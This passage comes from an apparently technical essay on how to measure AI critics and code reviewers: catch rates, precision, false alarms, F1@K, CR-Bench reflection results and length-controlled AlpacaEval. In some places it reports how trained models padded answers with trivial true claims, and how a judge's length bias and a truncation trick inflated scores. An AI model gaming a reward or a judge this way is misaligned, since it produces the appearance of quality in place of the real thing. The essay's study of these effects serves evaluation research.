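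How to count nitpicks is a separate decision, because a claim can be true and still waste the reader's time. Fact-checking has a similar problem with statements that are correct but irrelevant to the question. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) found that removing irrelevant statements lowered precision by 4 to 15 percentage points for every training method whose models gave long answers. One method rewarded any statement that had supporting evidence, and 36% of the resulting model's biographies contained irrelevant statements. If nitpicks count as correct, a critic trained for precision could likewise raise its score by adding true but trivial remarks. Reporting precision both with and without nitpicks would show this.

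### "At least one fake problem"

OpenAI's contractors rated each critique as a whole instead of labeling each claim. In separate questions, they rated whether the critique had at least one nitpick and whether it had at least one "fake problem", on a scale from 1 (no) to 7 (yes), with 4 meaning unsure. The fake-problem rating reflects how sure the contractor was that the critique had a false claim, not how many it had, so a critique with one obvious false claim scores the same 7 as a critique with five.

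The share of critiques with at least one false claim rises with the number of claims, even if per-claim precision stays the same. Suppose half of imaginary critic A's claims are false, and two fifths of imaginary critic B's. If A makes six claims per critique and B makes three, 98% of A's critiques and 78% of B's contain at least one false claim. If A made only two claims per critique, it would look more reliable than B, even though a larger share of its claims is false. A far better critic, with only one false claim in ten, would look about as bad as B if it made 14 or 15 claims per critique.

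The score can also understate the burden on the reader. McAleese and colleagues compared ratings of critiques of the same code in pairs, counting a tie as half a win for each. Suppose a perfectly accurate rater gives a 7 to any critique that contains a fake problem and a 1 to any that doesn't. A's six-claim critique and B's three-claim critique would both score 7 in about 77% of pairs. With ties counted as half, A would have the higher score in 60% of comparisons, although it makes two and a half times as many false claims.

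The paper's appendix includes a CriticGPT critique of some encryption code. The caption states that at least one of the comments is a hallucinated bug but does not identify it. One comment warns that the `Crypto` module name of the pycryptodome library can clash with an older, insecure library, and adds that pycryptodome prefers the name `Cryptodome`. The risk of a clash is real, but the detail about the preferred name is wrong, because `Cryptodome` belongs to a sister package. If this comment is the hallucinated bug, whether the warning counts as false depends on whether we split it from that detail.

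McAleese and colleagues found that raters agreed significantly less on these questions than on whether a critique included the known bug. This is unsurprising, because the raters had a description of that bug but had to judge every other claim for themselves. The catch rate is therefore more reliable than the judgments about other claims, which any correction for length has to use.

Rater mistakes also make longer critiques more likely to be marked as containing a fake problem. Suppose a critic never makes a false claim, but a rater wrongly judges 5% of true claims to be false. The rater would report a fake problem in 5% of critiques with one claim, 26% of those with six and 64% of those with twenty. If raters label each claim separately, they still make these mistakes, but the apparent share of false claims stays at 5% whatever the length. The experimenter can then also report the number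 of false claims per critique.

### False alarms on clean work

An experimenter can also give the critic items with no planted errors and count every flag as a false alarm. This only works if the items have no other errors.

For a study of scientific results, Dong built 74 supposedly clean packages, each with a program, its inputs, a log of the run and a short report. Automated checks had confirmed that rerunning each program gave the reported value. Over four readings, the auditor flagged 12 of the 74 packages, or 16%, but eight of those flags were correct. In seven packages, the report said that the program read its inputs from a file when it did not. Two packages, including one of those seven, labelled a number as having no unit although the code's documentation gave one. The other four flags were based on wrong calculations or, in one case, on a syntax error that did not exist. The auditor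 therefore wrongly flagged about 5% of the packages, rather than the 16% first counted.

The same thing happened in Dong's study of data tables. In a trial run, a table and its description used different names for one column, and Dong corrected this before the main test. The auditor then flagged 4 of 140 clean tables, each time asking for fuller column descriptions. Dong concludes that researchers should read every flag on a clean item, because otherwise a false-positive rate "can measure the evaluator".

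Reading the flags can also confirm that a critic is unreliable. A second model flagged 67 of the same 140 clean tables. In at least 48 cases it made a statement that the file contradicted, such as a wrong number of rows. Language models made all of these judgements, and one of the raters was the AI agent that designed and ran the studies, so people need to check the exact counts.

Some flags remain unresolved even after close reading. In another test, the auditor flagged 20 of 150 programs that had passed all their hidden tests. A model extracted the inputs mentioned in each complaint, and Dong ran the program and a reference solution on them. Their outputs differed for 2 of the flagged programs and matched for 9. The other 9 complaints yielded no valid input to test. Matching outputs didn't prove a complaint wrong, since it might have concerned something else. Counting all 20 flags as false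 would give an error rate of 13%, which looks precise but hides this uncertainty.

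## What do the results show once they are divided by the number of claims?

If a longer critique catches more errors partly because it is longer, an obvious correction is to divide its results by the number of claims. Researchers do this in several ways, and the choice of measure can change which of two critics ranks higher.

Suppose a critic reviews *N* pieces of work. Altogether it makes *T* claims, *F* of them false, and catches *E* planted errors.

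| Measure | Formula | How a critic can improve it |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors caught per claim | *E* / *T* | Name each error once, then stop |
| Per-claim precision | (*T* − *F*) / *T* | Make only safe claims |
| False claims per item (lower is better) | *F* / *N* | Make fewer claims, or better ones |
| Signal-to-noise ratio | (*T* − *F*) / *F* | Make only safe claims |

Precision here counts every claim that isn't false as correct. A stricter version counts only claims that identify a planted error, and the two can differ enormously. The **signal-to-noise ratio** is precision on a different scale. A precision of 50% is a ratio of 1, 80% is a ratio of 4 and 90% is a ratio of 9, so the ratio makes differences between good critics look larger.

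### When dividing overcorrects

Take the imaginary critics A and B again, whose claims have a 15% and a 20% chance of naming the one planted error, and a 50% and a 40% chance of being false. The measures come out as follows:

| | A, 2 claims | A, 6 claims | B, 3 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 28% | 62% | 49% |
| Planted errors caught per claim | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Per-claim precision | 50% | 50% | 60% |
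| False claims per item | 1.0 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

B has higher precision than A at any length, which is the correct ranking because B is better in both respects. B also catches more planted errors per claim, but A's figure drops by a quarter when it writes more, because its later claims often report an error it has already caught.

Dividing by the number of claims can reverse a ranking. In CRBugBench, Claude Opus 5 caught 86.0% of the bugs with 5.76 claims per review, or 0.15 per claim. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught 43.8% with 2.58 claims per review, or 0.17 per claim. By that measure Haiku looks slightly better, yet Opus 5 was 15 points ahead when only the top claim of each review counted.

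List length also confounds precision, though less severely. Critics tend to put their best claims first, so longer lists usually have lower precision, and a difference in precision between two critics can be partly due to a difference in length.

### Recall that stops at *K* claims

Researchers who measure the accuracy of long answers have a harder version of this problem, because nobody can list every fact that a good biography should contain. Wei and colleagues proposed a way around this in 2024. The experimenter picks a number *K* of correct claims that a reader would want, and recall stops growing once the answer has that many. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) gives the definitions, with *S* supported claims and *U* unsupported ones:

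```
precision = S / (S + U)
recall@K  = min(S / K, 1)
F1@K      = 2 × precision × recall@K / (precision + recall@K)
```

**F1@K** is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays low if either is low. *FactReasoner* (2025) gives an example with a precision of 0.43 and an F1@K of 0.57 at *K* = 7. Those figures fit an answer with 6 supported statements out of 14. Adding a seventh supported statement would bring recall to 1 and raise the score to 0.64. Adding an eighth would raise it only to 0.67, because recall could not increase any further.

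The cap removes much of the reward for very long lists, but a critic with fewer than *K* correct claims can still raise its score by adding more. In that range the formula simplifies to 2*S* / (*S* + *U* + *K*), so another claim raises the expected score whenever its chance of being correct is more than half the current score. At a score of 0.57, a new claim needs to be at least 29% likely to be right. At a score of 0.10, the chance only has to exceed 5%, so a weak critic can improve its F1 by adding claims that are nearly all false. The same holds for ordinary F1, with the number of known errors in place of *K*.

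Choosing *K* is awkward. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) does not use a version that sets *K* to the median number of claims in a dataset, which it calls "semi-arbitrary". It reports the number of supported claims next to precision instead. The reasoning model QwQ-32B had lower precision than the ordinary model Qwen 2.5 32B (38% against 51%) but gave more supported claims per answer (27.3 against 21.9). DeepSeek-R1 also had lower precision than its ordinary counterpart DeepSeek-V3 (45% against 55%), but it gave fewer supported claims as well (27.0 against 30.7). Precision alone would not have shown that QwQ gave more supported claims than its counterpart while R1 gave fewer.

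A reference list removes the need to guess *K*. *Beyond Precision* (2026) builds one from documents retrieved for each question, and *Precise Information Control* sets *K* to the number of claims supplied in the input. Planted errors also provide such a list. If *K* is the number of planted errors and only claims that name a planted error count towards recall, recall@K equals the catch rate.

### A second pass in CR-Bench

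Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *CR-Bench*, tested whether a model catches more bugs if it goes back over its own review. They started from SWE-Bench, which contains real software issues and the patches that fixed them. For each patch, they looked up which earlier pull requests had introduced the faulty lines. They kept the case if there was exactly one and a language model judged that careful review might have caught the bug. The subset they checked by hand has 174 pull requests, each with one known bug.

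One agent reviewed each pull request once. The other used Reflexion, a method in which a model criticises and revises its own output. After its first review, the model received a prompt stating that it had probably missed important bugs, that it should remove only obvious false positives, and "When in doubt, KEEP the issue." Claude Sonnet 4.5 then classified each comment as a hit on the known bug, a valid suggestion about something else, or noise (incorrect, irrelevant or not actionable).

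| | Catch rate | Comments that hit the known bug | Hits and valid suggestions | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, one pass | 18.39% | 3.51% | 74.29% | 2.89 |
| GPT-5-mini, second pass | 27.59% | 3.19% | 47.72% | 0.91 |
| GPT-5.2, one pass | 27.01% | 3.56% | 83.63% | 5.11 |
| GPT-5.2, second pass | 32.76% | 5.10% | 66.10% | 1.95 |

The second and third columns both measure per-claim precision. For the same comments from GPT-5.2's single pass, the strict measure is under 4% and the generous one is over 80%.

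The researchers don't give the number of comments, but we can work it out. The catch rate is hits divided by bugs, and strict precision is hits divided by comments. With one bug per pull request, dividing the first by the second leaves comments per pull request:

```
GPT-5-mini, one pass:     18.39 / 3.51 = 5.2
GPT-5-mini, second pass:  27.59 / 3.19 = 8.6
GPT-5.2, one pass:        27.01 / 3.56 = 7.6
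GPT-5.2, second pass:     32.76 / 5.10 = 6.4
```

This calculation relies on the published formulas, which use the same count of hits in both measures. If the researchers counted two comments on the same bug as two hits when they calculated precision, the true numbers of comments are higher.

GPT-5-mini wrote 65% more comments on the second pass. If each comment has a fixed, independent chance of naming the bug, and 5.2 comments catch 18.4% of the bugs, then 8.6 comments should catch 28.5%. The second pass caught 27.6%. The extra comments can therefore account for the whole gain, and we have no reason to think that reviewing the code again made the model better at recognising bugs.

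GPT-5.2 is different. It wrote fewer comments with the second pass, and the same calculation predicts that its catch rate should have fallen to 23.4%, but it rose to 32.8%. The comments themselves improved, though the second pass may not be the reason, because the two agents also had different instructions for the first review. The one-pass prompt asked for potential bugs, unhandled edge cases and performance problems, while the Reflexion agent's first prompt told the model to report only bugs it was confident about. The Reflexion agent also caught only ten more bugs than the one-pass agent, out of 174.

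Multiplying the comment counts by the shares in each group shows where the noise came from:

| Comments per pull request | Known bug | Valid suggestions | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, one pass | 0.18 | 3.7 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5-mini, second pass | 0.28 | 3.9 | 4.5 |
| GPT-5.2, one pass | 0.27 | 6.1 | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.2, second pass | 0.33 | 3.9 | 2.2 |

Nearly all of GPT-5-mini's additional comments were noise, about 34 for each additional bug caught. GPT-5.2 added less noise, about 16 comments per additional bug, but it also made a third fewer valid suggestions. Both changes lowered its signal-to-noise ratio, while its strict precision rose. Its comments therefore improved if only the known bugs matter, but got worse as general feedback.

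### The reversal in CR-Bench-v2

Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *CR-Bench-v2*, repeated the comparison on 174 pull requests with four models and three judges. They dropped precision and the signal-to-noise ratio, and reported the catch rate and the share of useful comments, meaning hits and valid suggestions together. They also tested Gemini Code Assist, a commercial reviewer whose underlying model is not public. These are averages over the three judges:

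| | Catch rate, one pass | Catch rate, second pass | Useful, one pass | Useful, second pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 28.9% | 33.0% | 86.2% | 89.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 23.4% | 33.7% | 69.0% | 72.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 14.0% | 21.6% | 64.5% | 68.6% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 7.1% | 13.4% | 53.3% | 61.2% |
| Gemini Code Assist | 8.1% | not run | 78.0% | not run |

The second pass now improved both measures for every model. Pereira and colleagues conclude that self-reflection improves detection without reducing usefulness. Their earlier study had found that it improved detection but reduced usefulness.

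A change of judge can't explain this, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged both studies. Its verdicts on the one-pass reviews barely moved, but its verdicts on the second-pass reviews changed completely:

| Useful comments according to Claude Sonnet 4.5 | *CR-Bench* | *CR-Bench-v2* |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, one pass | 74.3% | 74.8% |
| GPT-5-mini, second pass | 47.7% | 78.5% |
| GPT-5.2, one pass | 83.6% | 81.7% |
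| GPT-5.2, second pass | 66.1% | 89.5% |

The definition of noise did change. Under the main judging prompt of *CR-Bench-v2*, the judge labels a comment as noise only if it is really annoying or unhelpful, and otherwise as valid. We would expect this to raise usefulness for all reviews, but it didn't for the one-pass reviews. Perhaps the second-pass reviews had contained more borderline comments, which counted as valid under the softer wording. But the researchers also tried a strict prompt that classed speculation without evidence as noise, and the second-pass reviews still scored higher with all three judges. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the scores were 50.7% for the second pass and 38.2% for one pass. The researchers ran this check only on GPT-5.2, so the new definition could still explain part of GPT-5-mini's 31-point rise.

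The most likely explanation is that the second-pass comments were different. In the appendix to the first study, the request to look for missed bugs breaks off mid-sentence. In the second study, the sentence continues with a list of things to look for, such as invalid assumptions and missing validation, and a request not to repeat issues from the previous review. We don't know whether the models in the first study received the incomplete sentence or it was only a printing error.

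*CR-Bench-v2* gives no comment counts in its results appendix, but its account of the human labelling mentions about 1,600 comments from GPT-5.2's second pass. That is 9.2 per pull request, compared with the 6.4 we calculated for the first study. Either the model wrote new and longer reviews, or the first study counted repeated hits and our 6.4 is too low. *CR-Bench-v2* also reports that none of its new judging runs needed a fallback label. If failed judgements defaulted to noise in the first study, that would also fit the difference, but neither paper reports that they did.

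Without the missing counts, we can't tell whether the second pass caught more bugs only because it wrote more. Suppose GPT-5.2's one-pass agent still averaged 7.6 comments. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, it caught 26.4% of the bugs. Going from 7.6 to 9.2 comments should then raise the catch rate to 31.0%. The second pass reached 32.2%, so length would explain most of the gain. GPT-5.2's gain was also not statistically significant under any of the three judges, so the first study provides only weak evidence that GPT-5.2 improved by more than length can explain. For the other three models, eight of nine comparisons showed a statistically significant gain, but we have no comment counts for them.

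A higher share of useful comments doesn't mean less noise either. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated 25.2% of GPT-5-mini's comments as noise after one pass and 21.5% after two. If the second pass increased the number of comments by more than 17%, a programmer would still have had more noise to read. With the comment counts from the first study, noise would have risen from 1.3 comments per pull request to 1.9.

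### How much the judge matters

The share of comments rated useful depends heavily on the judge and the prompt. For the same set of one-pass comments by GPT-5.2, it ranged from 15.4% to 99.1% across the three judges and three prompts in *CR-Bench-v2*. The lowest figure came from a prompt that Pereira and colleagues call lenient, which asked the judge to be generous but never defined noise. With every judge, this prompt produced a lower share of useful comments than the main prompt did. The catch rate for the same comments varied much less, from 21.8% to 31.0%.

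People disagree about these labels too. Three expert developers labelled 60 comments from GPT-5.2's second pass, and each pair of developers agreed on between 48% and 75% of the labels. Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched the majority label for 72% of the comments. The judges nearly always agreed on which agent was better but not on the usefulness figures themselves, so these figures are much more informative for comparing agents under one judge than on their own.

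### A second review in the same session

*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested repeated review differently. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. In one condition, it reviewed each piece in the session that had produced it. In another, it did this twice, with the first review still in view.

The second review averaged 5.5 findings per piece, of which 1.1 matched a planted error. In the original version of the paper, the single review averaged 4.8 findings and 1.2 matches, so the second review seemed to add only padding. Song has since excluded one run of uncertain origin, and the single review now averages 5.6 findings and 1.4 matches. The two reviews are therefore about the same length, but a fifth of the second review's findings match a planted error, compared with a quarter of the single review's. Song did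 not find a significant difference in F1 between the two conditions.

When the model reviewed the work in a fresh session without the earlier conversation, it made 4.5 findings and matched 1.4 errors, as many as the single review matched with a longer list. Song doesn't claim that this is a robust advantage. The fresh sessions produced English reviews, so Song's Korean keyword matching may have missed some of their catches.

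### High ratios from critics that find little

A critic can get perfect precision by making a single claim that is almost certain to be correct. Chen and colleagues point out that one correct fact scores as well as fifty and is much easier to produce. When they trained a model on the most precise of ten sampled answers to each question, its precision rose from 45% to 56%, but the number of supported claims per answer fell from 23.5 to 17.5.

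Rewarding precision directly also led the model to fill its answers with true statements that had less to do with the question. Precision rose to 70% and the number of supported claims rose too, but the less relevant statements led a language-model judge to prefer the original model's answers more often than not. Chen and colleagues' reward divides the number of supported claims by the total number of claims plus one. The added one avoids division by zero, but it also means that an answer whose only claim is correct scores just 0.5, while an answer with fifty claims, all correct, scores 0.98.

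This problem also occurs outside training. In *CR-Bench-v2*, 78.0% of Gemini Code Assist's comments were useful, which ranked third among the nine systems, but it caught 8.1% of the known bugs, which ranked eighth. The uncertainty range for its usefulness is also much wider than GPT-5.2's, which suggests that it made few comments. A team that chose a reviewer by usefulness would prefer Gemini Code Assist to GPT-5-mini with a second pass, even though the latter caught four times as many bugs.

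*OpenCodeReview* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) reports the counts missing from the *CR-Bench* papers. It compares its own review tool with the review commands in two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, on 200 pull requests with 1,505 known issues. Precision here is the strict version, which counts a comment as correct only if it matches a known issue.

| Tool and model | Comments per pull request | Unmatched comments per pull request | Precision | Catch rate |
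|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCodeReview, GPT-5.5 | 3.6 | 2.5 | 32.1% | 15.5% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 27.8% | 4.9% |
| OpenCodeReview, Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 37.8% | 11.7% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 15.9% | 12.7% |
| OpenCodeReview, Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.4 | 2.9 | 33.9% | 20.0% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.6 | 29.9 | 27.7 | 7.2% | 28.9% |

With GPT-5.5, the two tools are 4 points apart in precision, but OpenCodeReview caught three times as many issues. Its precision didn't drop the way it usually does with a longer list, so length alone probably doesn't explain its lead. With Claude Opus 4.8, the catch rates are almost equal, but Claude Code made three and a half times as many unmatched comments. Both comparisons favour OpenCodeReview fairly clearly, although the tool's developers ran them.

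The results are hard to judge for Claude Opus 4.6, with which Claude Code caught 134 more known issues than OpenCodeReview but made 5,091 more comments, or 38 for each additional catch. (Li and colleagues also give a lower total for Claude Code in their text, but the larger one used here fits their published precision.) OpenCodeReview has a much higher F1, at 25% against 12%. This follows from the threshold derived above, because an additional comment needs about a one-in-eight chance of matching an issue to improve an F1 of 25%, and Claude Code's additional comments matched about one time in 38. Someone reviewing security-critical code might still want the 134 additional catches, depending on how much trouble false claims cause them.

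### Which numbers belong together

A catch rate should be reported with the number of false claims per item. A precision, usefulness or signal-to-noise figure should be reported with both the catch rate and the number of claims per item. Researchers most often leave out the number of claims, although it is the easiest of these figures to supply because it doesn't need a judge. Multiplying it by the share of claims that are false gives the number of false claims per item, which the reader of a critique has to deal with. If Pereira and colleagues published the average number of comments for each of the nine systems in *CR-Bench-v2*, anyone could check in a few minutes how much of the second pass's gain comes from length.

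## How can two critics be compared at equal length, and when does that hide real skill?

Dividing by the number of claims can reverse a ranking, as it did with Claude Opus 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. An experimenter can instead compare both critics' catch rates at the same number of claims, *k*. Of the four common designs, one sets *k* before the critics start writing, and the other three adjust for length afterwards.

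### Setting a claim budget

The simplest design is to state the limit in the instructions, for example, "List the three most serious problems in this program." The critic is given the limit before it writes, so it can choose its claims to fit.

Comparing critics under the same claim budget assumes that both use the whole budget and that their claims are about the same size. A cautious critic allowed up to three claims may make only one. If it must make exactly three, it may invent the other two, much as GPT-4o added false corrections when a prompt overstated the number of errors in a student's passage. The budget should also count separate allegations, because one comment can contain several.

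*FLAWS*, the benchmark of scientific papers with planted errors, asked each model to rank the ten most significant errors in a paper. The models sometimes listed fewer when they could not find ten, so even a shared limit did not guarantee equal length.

### Cutting a critique to *k* claims

If a critic ranks its claims, the experimenter can keep the first *k* and ignore the rest. One set of critiques is then enough to compare the critics at several lengths.

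The results depend on how well each critic ranks its claims. A critic that lists the planted error fourth gets no credit at *k* = 3, even if its first three claims describe real flaws that nobody planted. Cutting reviews to *k* claims also doesn't equalise their length if some have fewer than *k* to begin with. In CRBugBench, four of the five models discussed earlier averaged fewer than three claims per review, so comparing their top-five and top-ten catch rates with those of Claude Opus 5 is not a comparison at equal length.

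The choice of *k* can change the ranking too. With ten candidates per paper, DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 and GPT-5 did best in *FLAWS*, but their accuracy fell more sharply than other models' as the list got shorter. With one candidate, every model identified 5–10% of the errors, and GPT-5 and Grok 4 did best.

Many critics don't rank their claims. The experimenter could pick *k* of them at random, but there is no need to actually draw a sample. Suppose a critique has *n* claims, of which *h* name the planted error. There are `C(n, k)` ways to choose *k* claims, and `C(n − h, k)` of them leave out every claim that names the error. The exact average over all possible choices is therefore:

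`chance of a catch with k claims = 1 − C(n − h, k) / C(n, k)`

There are 20 ways to choose three claims from a critique of six. If one claim names the error, ten of those choices leave that claim out, so the critique scores 0.5. If two claims name the error, only four choices leave out both, and the score is 0.8. Researchers use the same formula to estimate pass@k from a larger number of attempts. When a program has several planted errors, the experimenter applies the formula to each error, using the number of claims that name it as *h*, and averages the results. If *f* of the *n* claims are false, the shortened critique of *k* claims contains *kf*/*n* false claims on average.

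Choosing claims at random understates the skill of a critic that puts its best claims first. In the earlier example of a ranked list, the chance of catching the error fell from 30% for the first claim to 7% for the sixth. The first three claims catch the error 52% of the time, but three chosen at random catch it only 39%. A critic asked for only three claims would probably have written something close to the first three.

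### Matching critiques of equal length

An experimenter who can't change the critiques can compare catch rates on just the programs where both critics made the same number of claims. This requires no assumption about how the catch rate grows with length.

Matching critiques by number of claims assumes that the matched programs are typical, and they often aren't. Suppose one critic always writes six claims, while the other usually writes three and reaches six only when a program is full of obvious bugs. Their critiques then match only on programs that were unusually easy for the second critic. Using the same programs for both critics doesn't solve this, because matching still selects programs by how one critic responded.

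Matching also discards data. With Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code wrote almost seven times as many comments per pull request as OpenCodeReview, so few, if any, of their critiques would match.

### Fitting a regression

A regression uses all the critiques. The experimenter fits an equation that uses the critic, the number of claims and the item's difficulty to predict whether a critique catches the planted error, then calculates each critic's predicted catch rate at the same number of claims, *k*.

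The formula `1 − (1 − p)^k` suggests a suitable equation. Writing *P* for the catch rate and taking logarithms twice gives:

```
log(−log(1 − P)) = log(k) + log(−log(1 − p))
```

The last term depends on the critic and the item, so an experimenter can fit:

```
log(−log(1 − P)) = critic + item difficulty + b × log(k)
```

*b* is 1 if all claims are equally good and independent, and smaller if later claims are weaker or repeat earlier ones. In CRBugBench, GPT-5.6 Sol's gain from the prompt for comprehensive reviews implies a *b* of about 0.6.

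The estimate of *b* can be badly wrong if the number of claims depends on what the critic noticed. For example, a critic might always write two nitpicks and add a third claim only when it recognises the planted error. Its critiques would then catch the error exactly when they contain three claims. The regression would attribute every catch to length and predict a catch rate near zero at *k* = 2, even if the critic is very good.

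To avoid this, the experimenter can randomly ask each critic for two, four or six claims and use the requested number in the regression instead of the number the critic wrote. Random requests also provide data on each critic at all three lengths, so the regression doesn't have to extrapolate for a critic that never writes more than three claims unless asked.

### Critics A and B at three and six claims

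The imaginary critic A catches 62% of the errors with its usual six claims, and B catches 49% with its usual three. At equal length, B leads:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 claims | 39% | 49% |
| 6 claims | 62% | 74%, if B's later claims are as good as its first three |

The experimenter can get the first row by shortening A's critiques, but the second row requires claims that B never wrote. B may have stopped at three because it had nothing else worth reporting, in which case its next three claims would be worse. If each of those had a 5% chance of naming the error instead of 20%, B would catch 56% of errors with six claims, and A would be the better critic at that length. B keeps its lead only if each added claim has at least about a 10% chance.

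The only way to find out is to get more claims from B, either by asking for six or by running it again and adding any new claims to the list. B may be better for a reader who wants three claims, and A for one who wants six.

### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

Regression on length became popular through the evaluation of chatbots. AlpacaEval is a benchmark in which a GPT-4 Turbo judge compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model, also GPT-4 Turbo. The model's win rate is the average probability that the judge prefers its answer. The judge tends to prefer long answers. The original designers didn't control for length because people had shown similar biases in the data they analysed, but the judge's preference was easy to exploit. The baseline model scored 22.9% against its own standard answers when prompted to be concise, and 64.3% when prompted to give as much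 detail as possible.

To correct for this, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, fitted a logistic regression with three terms:

```
P(model wins) = logistic( model + φ × tanh(d / s) + instruction )
```

The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^−x), turns any number into a probability. The *model* term is the difference in general quality between the evaluated model and the baseline. In the length term, *d* is the difference in length between the two answers, *s* is the standard deviation of that difference, and *φ* is a fitted weight. The function tanh flattens out for large values, so extra length has less effect as the difference grows. The *instruction* term accounts for instructions on which the baseline is unusually strong or weak.

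After fitting the equation, the researchers set the length term to zero and average the predicted probabilities over all instructions. Suppose a model has a *model* term of −0.4 and a *φ* of 1, its answers are one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, and the instruction term is zero. Since tanh(1) is 0.76, its raw win rate is logistic(0.36), or 59%. Removing the length term lowers the win rate to logistic(−0.4), or 40%, so the model now loses most comparisons.

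The correction moved the June 2023 version of GPT-4 up 20 places on the leaderboard, as its win rate rose from 15.8% to 30.2%. Snorkel's Mistral-based model, whose answers were more than twice as long, dropped eight places as its win rate fell from 34.9% to 30.0%. Proprietary models generally gained because they often wrote shorter answers.

Dubois and colleagues checked their rankings against Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between answers from two anonymous models. They also compared the regression with two simpler corrections. The length-normalised win rate divides the raw win rate by a function of the difference in length. The length-balanced win rate is closer to matching, since it averages the win rate on instructions where the model wrote more than the baseline with the win rate on those where it wrote less.

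| Method | Rank correlation with Chatbot Arena | Variation between concise, standard and verbose prompts | Points gained by a truncation trick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 0.94 | 26% | 0.0 |
| Length-controlled | 0.98 | 10% | 8.5 |
| Length-normalised | 0.96 | 15% | 3.6 |
| Length-balanced | 0.95 | 15% | 40.8 |

Agreement with human votes improved, but it was already high. The correlations are based on 38 models, and the p-value for the improvement was 0.07, so the improvement may be due to chance.

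The truncation trick exploits the same weakness as the imaginary critic with two nitpicks. The researchers cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except where the full answer was much better than the baseline's and about as long. All the bad answers were then short, so a regression without a penalty on *φ* attributed their poor performance to length and raised the win rate from a raw 3.7% to 25.9%. With a small penalty, the regression attributes poor performance to the model first. This reduced the manipulated win rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw figure.

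AlpacaEval measures a judge's preferences, and Dubois and colleagues regard the judge's preference for longer answers as a bias in the measurement. In a test with planted errors, a critic that names an error has caught it, even if it does so only in its sixth claim. Controlling for length there removes real catches, so the experimenter needs a different reason for doing it.

### Uses and criticism since 2024

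Researchers still control for length when comparing answers. *Reference-Grounded Data Curation for Instruction-Following Thai-English Machine Translation* (2026) uses a simplified version of the AlpacaEval regression and says the regression needs about 400 items per comparison. Many tests of critics are smaller, including CR-Bench, which has 174 pull requests.

Arena-Hard-v2, another chatbot benchmark, controls for length by including it in a Bradley–Terry model, which converts pairwise comparisons into a score for each system. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) used the benchmark to compare training methods for a small language model. On hard prompts, the score of the paper's own method fell from 20.4 to 17.3 after length control. That was still the highest score, but the nearest competitor scored 16.9.

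One criticism is that length correction doesn't fully work. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) shows that a model's length-controlled win rate could vary from 23% to 29% depending on the length requested in the prompt. It argues that many questions have no well-defined expected length, and that evaluators should state the desired length in the instruction. For critics, the equivalent is a stated limit on the number of claims.

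The length correction may also penalise a model for how training changed its answers. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) reports that a model trained on preferences from a GPT-4o judge did unexpectedly badly on AlpacaEval. It gives the length correction as the likely reason, since this model's answers averaged about 200 characters longer than those of a comparison model. That explanation is plausible, but the length difference alone doesn't establish it.

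*JudgmentBench* (2026) tested how length affects human judges. People compared outputs designed to differ in quality, and the better output was longer in 99.3% of the original comparisons. The researchers then generated new versions in which the better output was shorter. In matched comparisons, the share of people who preferred the better output fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. The two figures average 57%, which is 7 points above chance, or about a third of the original 20-point advantage.

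The paper warns that the experiment can't separate a bias towards length from a preference for better content, even though the result looks like strong evidence of bias. A longer output may contain more useful analysis, and shortening it may remove some of that analysis.

In work closer to critiques, *XtraGPT* (2025) applied the length-controlled win rate to revisions of academic papers. Benchmarks of critics more often cut ranked lists after the first *k* items, as CRBugBench does. *FLAWS* also fits a regression to its results, which gives each model an ability score and a predicted accuracy at each *k*. GPT-5 has the highest score, at 2.10 (95% confidence interval 1.93 to 2.29). The researchers choose *k*, so it does not depend on what the model finds in a particular paper. But a single score per model can't fully describe models whose ranking changes with *k*.

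### When length is part of skill

A critic that recognises more flaws has more to write about. Suppose a program has six planted errors. An expert writes one correct claim about each and catches 100% of them, while a novice recognises only two, writes two correct claims and catches 33%. If an experimenter cuts both critiques to two claims, each catches 33% and the expert's advantage disappears.

Comparing the expert and the novice at six claims instead of two would preserve the expert's advantage. The novice would have to add four guesses, which would probably catch few errors and might include several false claims. So an equal-length comparison hides the ability to find more errors mainly when *k*, the number of claims compared, is small relative to the number of errors a good critic can find. Planting only one error per program reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the expert's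 first two claims may be about real flaws that nobody planted.

We can describe the disagreement with a small causal diagram, in which each arrow means "affects":

```
skill → quality of each claim → errors caught
skill → problems noticed → number of claims → errors caught
caution and instructions → number of claims → errors caught
```

The **total effect** of replacing one critic with another includes all three paths. The **direct effect** includes only the first path, because the number of claims is held fixed. The number of claims is a mediator, a variable through which the choice of critic affects the result. Dubois and colleagues use the same terms and describe their method as estimating a controlled direct effect.

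If the experimenter wants to measure skill, the confound is on the third path. Two equally skilled critics can write different amounts because one is told to report every suspicion and the other is told to report only severe bugs. Holding the number of claims constant removes this difference, but it also blocks the second path, which is part of skill.

Differences in caution between the two critics can even distort the direct effect. If a skilled critic and a less skilled one write the same number of claims, the skilled critic may have left out more of the errors it suspected. The two then differ in caution as well as skill, and the greater caution may itself have raised the average quality of the skilled critic's claims.

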